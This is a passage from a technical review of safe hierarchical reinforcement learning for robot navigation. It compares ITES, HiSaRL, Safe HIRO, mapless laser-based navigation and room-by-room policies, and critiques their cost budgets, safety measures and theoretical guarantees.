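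1. The program takes a state and a subgoal, and draws a random number n between 1 and 19.
2. The world model predicts the next n states, with the current lower-level policy choosing the actions.
3. The cost model estimates the probability that the last of these states is safe.
4. The lower level's training objective rewards a high probability, alongside progress towards the subgoal.

If an imagined journey is unsafe on three of its 19 steps, a random draw picks an unsafe step 16% of the time. Over many updates, the lower level therefore learns from the average safety of the whole journey. This average is close to the turn cost, one of the four possible definitions of V^s, divided by the number of steps. Like the turn cost, it works poorly for someone who wants no contact at all, because a single touch lowers the average by only a nineteenth.

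Gorbov and colleagues also tried adding up the predicted costs of all the imagined steps. This made training less stable and the agent less safe. They attribute this to exploding gradients (training corrections that grow out of control) and to the world model's errors, which build up over long predictions.

The ITES paper mentions that the imagined check could go into the higher level's objective instead. This would have closely resembled PIPER's V^s(s,g), which predicts how safely the current lower level will travel to a given subgoal. ITES puts the check in the lower level because that level learns its job faster. So ITES has a score for the end point and a critic for the rest of the episode, but nothing at the higher level that estimates the safety of the path to a single subgoal.

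Both levels also depend on the same cost model. After 30,000 random steps of preparation, it recognised only 20 to 30% of the dangerous states in one maze, and it needed about 500,000 training steps to become competent. Until then, if the cost model misses a danger at the subgoal, it also misses that danger in the imagined journey.

### What the budget allows

Gorbov and colleagues tested ITES on three long tasks. In a C-shaped and a W-shaped maze, the four-legged Ant robot had up to 500 steps to reach a goal, and each step within a set distance of a wall added 1 to the safety cost. In the third task, a robot arm had 100 steps to push an object to a target, and each step the object spent in a hazardous area added 1 to the safety cost.

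| Task | Success rate | Average cost | Budget | Budget as a share of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 0.88 | 15.2 ± 17.3 | 25 | 5% |
| W-shaped maze | 0.35 | 183 ± 16.5 | 200 | 40% |
| Pusher | 0.42 | 12.8 ± 0.9 | 25 | 25% |

The average cost was within the budget in all three tasks, but the budgets allow many unsafe steps. In the W-shaped maze, Ant spent an average of 183 steps per episode too close to a wall, more than a third of a full-length episode. The cost counts these steps, so it doesn't show how often Ant touched a wall.

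In the C-shaped maze, too, some attempts went over budget even though the average did not. The paper's abstract describes ITES as "consistently meeting the prescribed safety budget across seeds" (a seed is the random starting point of a training run). But because costs can't be negative, five runs that average 15.2 with none above the budget of 25 can have a standard deviation of at most about 14. If the 17.3 is a standard deviation across runs, as the shading in the paper's plots is, at least one run must have exceeded the budget. The abstract of the journal version, by Gorbov and colleagues, makes the more cautious claim that mean costs stayed below the budgets.

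#### Low cost by standing still

Three single-level safety methods, CUP, SafeDreamer and FOCOPS, also met the budget in the C-shaped maze, with average costs of 6.8, 13 and 19.4, but none of them ever reached the goal. According to Gorbov and colleagues, their costs were low mainly because the agent stayed where it was. The reward depended on straight-line distance to the goal, so going round an obstacle temporarily reduced the reward, and these agents never learned to do it. The most successful single-level agent practised on intermediate goals whenever it failed. It reached the goal in 38% of attempts, but its average cost was 83.6, more than three times the budget.

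Average cost alone therefore makes an agent that fails at its task look safe, and success rate alone would hide unsafe behavior. The journal abstract also mentions "constraint-compliant success rates", which presumably count only successes within the budget. Such a measure avoids both problems. For PIPER's preference, the equivalent would be the share of attempts that reach the goal without touching a wall.

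The advantage over single-level agents was smaller on an easier task. In a sparse-reward version of PointGoal1, where a simple robot crosses an open area with hazardous patches, ITES scored 8.6 with a cost of 33.5, and FOCOPS, a single-level agent, scored 7.6 with a cost of 22.9. Both costs were within the budget of 40. A designer who cared mostly about safety might well prefer FOCOPS there.

#### Removing one level's safety

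Comparing ITES with two other two-level agents shows more clearly what its safety parts contribute. One was HRAC, which has no safety terms, and the other was HRAC-LAG, which adds a multiplier on cost at the higher level. In the C-shaped maze, all three agents succeeded about equally often, so most of ITES's advantage in success over the single-level agents there must come from having two levels.

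The safety components reduced cost. Gorbov and colleagues report a 42% reduction in the C-shaped maze, apparently relative to HRAC-LAG, which would put HRAC-LAG's cost at about 26, just over the budget. They attribute HRAC-LAG's higher cost to its noisy cost estimates. In the pushing task, ITES also succeeded 18% more often than plain HRAC, perhaps because keeping the object out of the hazardous area also helped the arm push it in the right direction.

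They then removed the safety terms from one level at a time in the C-shaped maze. Safety terms at the higher level reduced the cost substantially, and adding them at the lower level reduced it further. Without them at the lower level, the cost also varied more, because the agent could still enter unsafe places on its way to a safe subgoal. This is the most direct evidence on PIPER's second remedy. Steering the higher level towards safe subgoals probably helps a good deal, but some danger remains unless the lower level also learns to avoid it.

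The lower level's check also seems to depend on the higher level. On PointGoal1, a single-level agent with the same imagined check was much less safe than ITES. It could look only ten steps ahead, because the world model's predictions were unreliable beyond that, and its goal was usually much further away. ITES set its subgoals ten steps ahead in this task, so the check could cover the whole path to each subgoal.

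The evidence for the cost critic is weaker. Gorbov and colleagues compared ITES with and without it on PointGoal1, which is an open area rather than a maze. It has hazards to cross or avoid, but no long walls that could hide a subgoal.

The mazes' fixed layout is another reason for caution. Ant's observations include its position and joints but not the walls, so the cost model can learn which coordinates are dangerous. PIPER's simulator places walls at random, so a cost model there would have to infer the danger from the map.

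### Keeping the robot close to the plan

ITES makes unsafe journeys less likely. Xiong and colleagues try to limit where the robot can go at all. Their high-level planner is a standard search algorithm that uses a map to find a series of subgoals, and their lower level is a learned controller. Between the two is a *Lyapunov function* V(x), where x is the robot's position relative to its current subgoal. It has to meet three conditions:

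- V is 0 at the subgoal.
- V is positive everywhere else.
- V falls on every step the controller takes.

V works like height in a bowl with the subgoal at the bottom. If the robot starts at a height of 3.5 and goes lower on every step, it cannot cross a rim at height 4. The positions below the rim form a *region of attraction*, and the robot stays inside it while heading for that subgoal.

The planner rejects a subgoal if the nearest obstacle lies inside the subgoal's region, which covers everywhere the robot might go near the subgoal. A subgoal 3 cm from a gatepost passes if the region extends 2 cm in that direction, and fails if it extends 4 cm. The less accurately the real controller moves, the larger the region and the wider the gaps the robot needs.

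Neighbouring regions overlap so that the robot can pass from one to the next. If it leaves both the region it came from and the one it is heading for, the program sends it back to the previous subgoal. This correction starts only after the robot has left both, so there must also be some free space outside the regions.

Across five versions of the learned Lyapunov function, its conditions failed on 0.07% of the test data on average and on 0.3% at worst. Xiong and colleagues then added errors to the inputs of a simulated sweeping robot, which would hit an obstacle if it strayed more than 30 cm from the plan. The robot always stayed within 15 cm when they disturbed only the controller's inputs, but it strayed much further when they also disturbed the Lyapunov function's inputs. It first collided when there were errors of 4 cm on 60% of steps. The safety estimate can therefore be a weak point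 itself. Xiong and colleagues state that a learned function of this kind provides no verifiable guarantee, because nobody has a model of the robot to check it against.

The region, like the certificate of Xie and colleagues, is valid only for a fixed controller, so the method would suit a frozen lower level better than the one in PIPER.

In *Safe Robot Navigation Using Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Roza, Rasheed and colleagues add a safety layer to HIRO. The resulting method, Safe HIRO, makes the path to a subgoal safer by correcting individual actions. Gorbov and colleagues point out that this layer needs a differentiable cost, one that changes smoothly, so that its slope can be used to work out the correction. A collision cost of 0 or 1 is flat almost everywhere, so it provides no such slope. They also list Safe HIRO as a method that doesn't generate safe subgoals.

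Safe HIRO and ITES were both tested on CarRun, a task in which a car should drive straight ahead as fast as allowed between two boundaries. With a cost based on distance to the boundaries, Safe HIRO earned a reward of 216 and ITES earned 750. Safe HIRO had the better safety score (−480 against −229, where lower is safer), but neither method entered the dangerous zone. When the cost could only be 0 or 1, Safe HIRO couldn't train at all. PIPER's maze has a map, so a designer could compute the distance to the nearest wall and use it as a smooth cost.

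### Subgoals within sight

A robot without a map can avoid subgoals behind walls by choosing only places it can see. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation with Congestion Estimation*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2025) divide the area around a wheeled robot into 225 sectors, 15 distances in each of 15 directions. A laser scanner detects which sectors are free, and the program removes the inaccessible ones from the higher level's options. The higher level also loses 20 points for a subgoal that is too near an obstacle or blocked by one. It loses 1 point for each subgoal it uses and gains 100 for reaching the destination.

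A laser can show that a place is free only if nothing blocks the beam, so this restriction should rule out most subgoals on the far side of a wall. But a laser beam is much narrower than a robot, and people may walk into the path later. The lower level therefore trains with a constraint on collisions.

The tests separate the two levels quite well. In an office with narrow passages, each agent made 100 attempts.

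| Agent | Reached the goal | Reached it without a collision | Collisions per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower level only, no safety constraint | 95% | 0% | 39.3 |
| Lower level only, with constraint | 98% | 42% | 15.3 |
| Both levels | 100% | 83% | 3.4 |

The three agents have nearly the same success rate, but they differ in how often they succeed without a collision. Constraining the lower level greatly increases the collision-free success rate, and adding subgoals then doubles it. In a home with narrow passages, the two agents without a higher level never reached the goal, while the full agent reached it without a collision in 92% of attempts.

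The office result also shows that collisions can be concentrated in a minority of attempts. The full agent averaged 3.37 collisions per attempt over 100 attempts, but it collided in only 17 of them, so those 17 averaged about 20 collisions each. This fits the argument by Li and colleagues that one violation tends to lead to more, and that an average is therefore a poor guide to a typical attempt.

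Moving obstacles are harder because a path that was clear when the higher level chose the subgoal can be blocked a few seconds later. In a simulated restaurant with 23 pedestrians, all attempts were collision-free when people walked at 0.5 metres per second, but only 78% were collision-free at 1.2 metres per second. For a physical robot, Gao and colleagues added a safeguard that blocks speed commands that would make the robot hit a pedestrian.

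They trained the two levels separately and then combined them, which avoids outdated records of the lower level. The 2024 navigation method that counts an attempt as solved only if it is free of collisions trains both levels together. Its subgoal policy learns from the experience of a lower-level policy that is still learning to stay within a limit on total cost. The subgoals can then reflect what happens on the way to them, but training becomes non-stationary because the lower level keeps changing.

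*Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) accounts for variation in cost. The lower level learns the distributions of reward and cost for reaching a goal, and the upper level uses them to search for a route. A designer can then limit how often the cost is high, not just its average.

### Multiplying the safety of each room

None of these methods proves that a whole route is safe. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues come closest in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024). They divide a large grid into rooms and train a separate lower-level policy for each exit direction. A policy succeeds only if it leaves the room through the right exit and avoids every bad state on the way, so its score accounts for the path as well as the exit. A planner then picks the series of exits with the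 best overall chance of success.

The chance of crossing several rooms safely is the product of the chances for each room, so it falls quickly as rooms are added. If each of the 15 turns in PIPER's maze were safe with probability 0.95, and the turns were independent, only 46% of attempts would be free of collisions. For 95% of attempts to be safe, each turn would need a probability of about 0.997. A V^s that is wrong by one percentage point could therefore be accurate enough to compare two subgoals but not to certify a whole attempt.

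The planner also has to account for the starting position. An exit can be safe to reach from a room's left-hand door but dangerous to reach from the right-hand one, if the path from the right passes through a bad state. A score based on the subgoal alone can't capture this difference, but V^s(s,g) can because it also depends on the gripper's position.

#### How much the guarantee guarantees

The planner can't work directly with a neural network in every room, so Delgrange and colleagues train a small model of each room along with its policy. They prove a limit on how far the model's estimate of success can be from the truth:

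error ≤ L / (ξ(1 − γ))

L measures how badly the model predicts the next state, from 0 for a perfect model to 1. ξ is the share of steps on which an episode restarts, so 1/ξ is the average episode length. Simulation can provide an estimate of L at any chosen level of confidence, such as 95%.

In their experiment, the limit is far too loose to be useful. The four policies had estimated L values between 0.48 and 0.78, with γ = 0.99. Even for a one-step episode, the error limit would be at least 48, while two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. For a limit of 0.1 with 100-step episodes, L would have to be below 0.00001. These estimates of L are pessimistic, since even a perfect model of a coin toss would get 0.5, but that doesn't make the guarantee stronger in practice.

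Combining the rooms adds another factor. The agent trains in each room from one mix of starting positions, but the planner may send it in with a different mix. One version of the proof raises the largest ratio between the two mixes to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of 1.1 and 100 states, the factor is about 13,800.

The experiments therefore matter more than the theorem. The agent had to cross a grid of rooms while avoiding moving adversaries, and it lost a life whenever it met one or ran out of time. In the last two columns, a later success counts for less, so the values are lower than the success rates.

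| Rooms | Lives | Success rate | Discounted success, predicted | Discounted success, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 0.49 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

Every predicted value was higher than the observed one, in one case by a factor of 43, although Delgrange and colleagues describe the two as close. Overestimates are the worse kind of error for safety. Only the one-life row resembles a preference for avoiding adversaries entirely, because an agent with three lives can meet two of them and still succeed.

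The approach still did better than a single-level agent, which learned to meet fewer adversaries but had trouble learning to reach the goal. Because the rooms were similar, it needed only four policies for nine rooms, instead of the 36 that separate training would have required. It might be possible to reuse policies across PIPER's four rooms in the same way, although their gates move from one maze to the next.

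### Where the costs come from

The methods differ in what they need to know about the environment, and in what their tests can show.

| Method | What it needs | What marks something as unsafe | Main safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITES (Gorbov and colleagues) | A hand-designed link between states and subgoals | A cost of 0 or 1 from the simulator | Average cost per episode |
| HiSaRL (Xiong and colleagues) | A map and a fixed controller | Obstacles on the map | Distance from the plan |
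| Safe HIRO (Roza and colleagues) | A differentiable cost | A smooth cost from the simulator | CarRun's own safety score |
| Mapless navigation (Gao and colleagues) | A laser scanner | Nearby obstacles and collisions | Success without a collision |
| Room-by-room policies (Delgrange and colleagues) | A simulator divided into rooms | Bad states that the designer lists | Success with lives remaining |

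None of these methods learns what is unsafe from human preferences. In ITES, the environment adds 1 to the cost for each step the agent spends too close to a wall, so the designer has already chosen what distance counts as too close. The ITES results are evidence that a two-level agent can act on a known safety signal, but not that it could learn the signal from people's comparisons.

Replacing the simulator's cost with a learned one wouldn't be simple. ITES's cost model learns from a label for every state, while PIPER's labels compare whole attempts. The step-by-step costs that Low and colleagues learn from safety labels would fit better. But when ITES checks an imagined journey, the cost model receives only the starting state and the predicted position in the subgoal space. In a maze, this input includes where the robot would be but not how fast it would be moving there. The model could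 learn that people dislike paths close to a gatepost, but not that they object only when the robot passes at speed.
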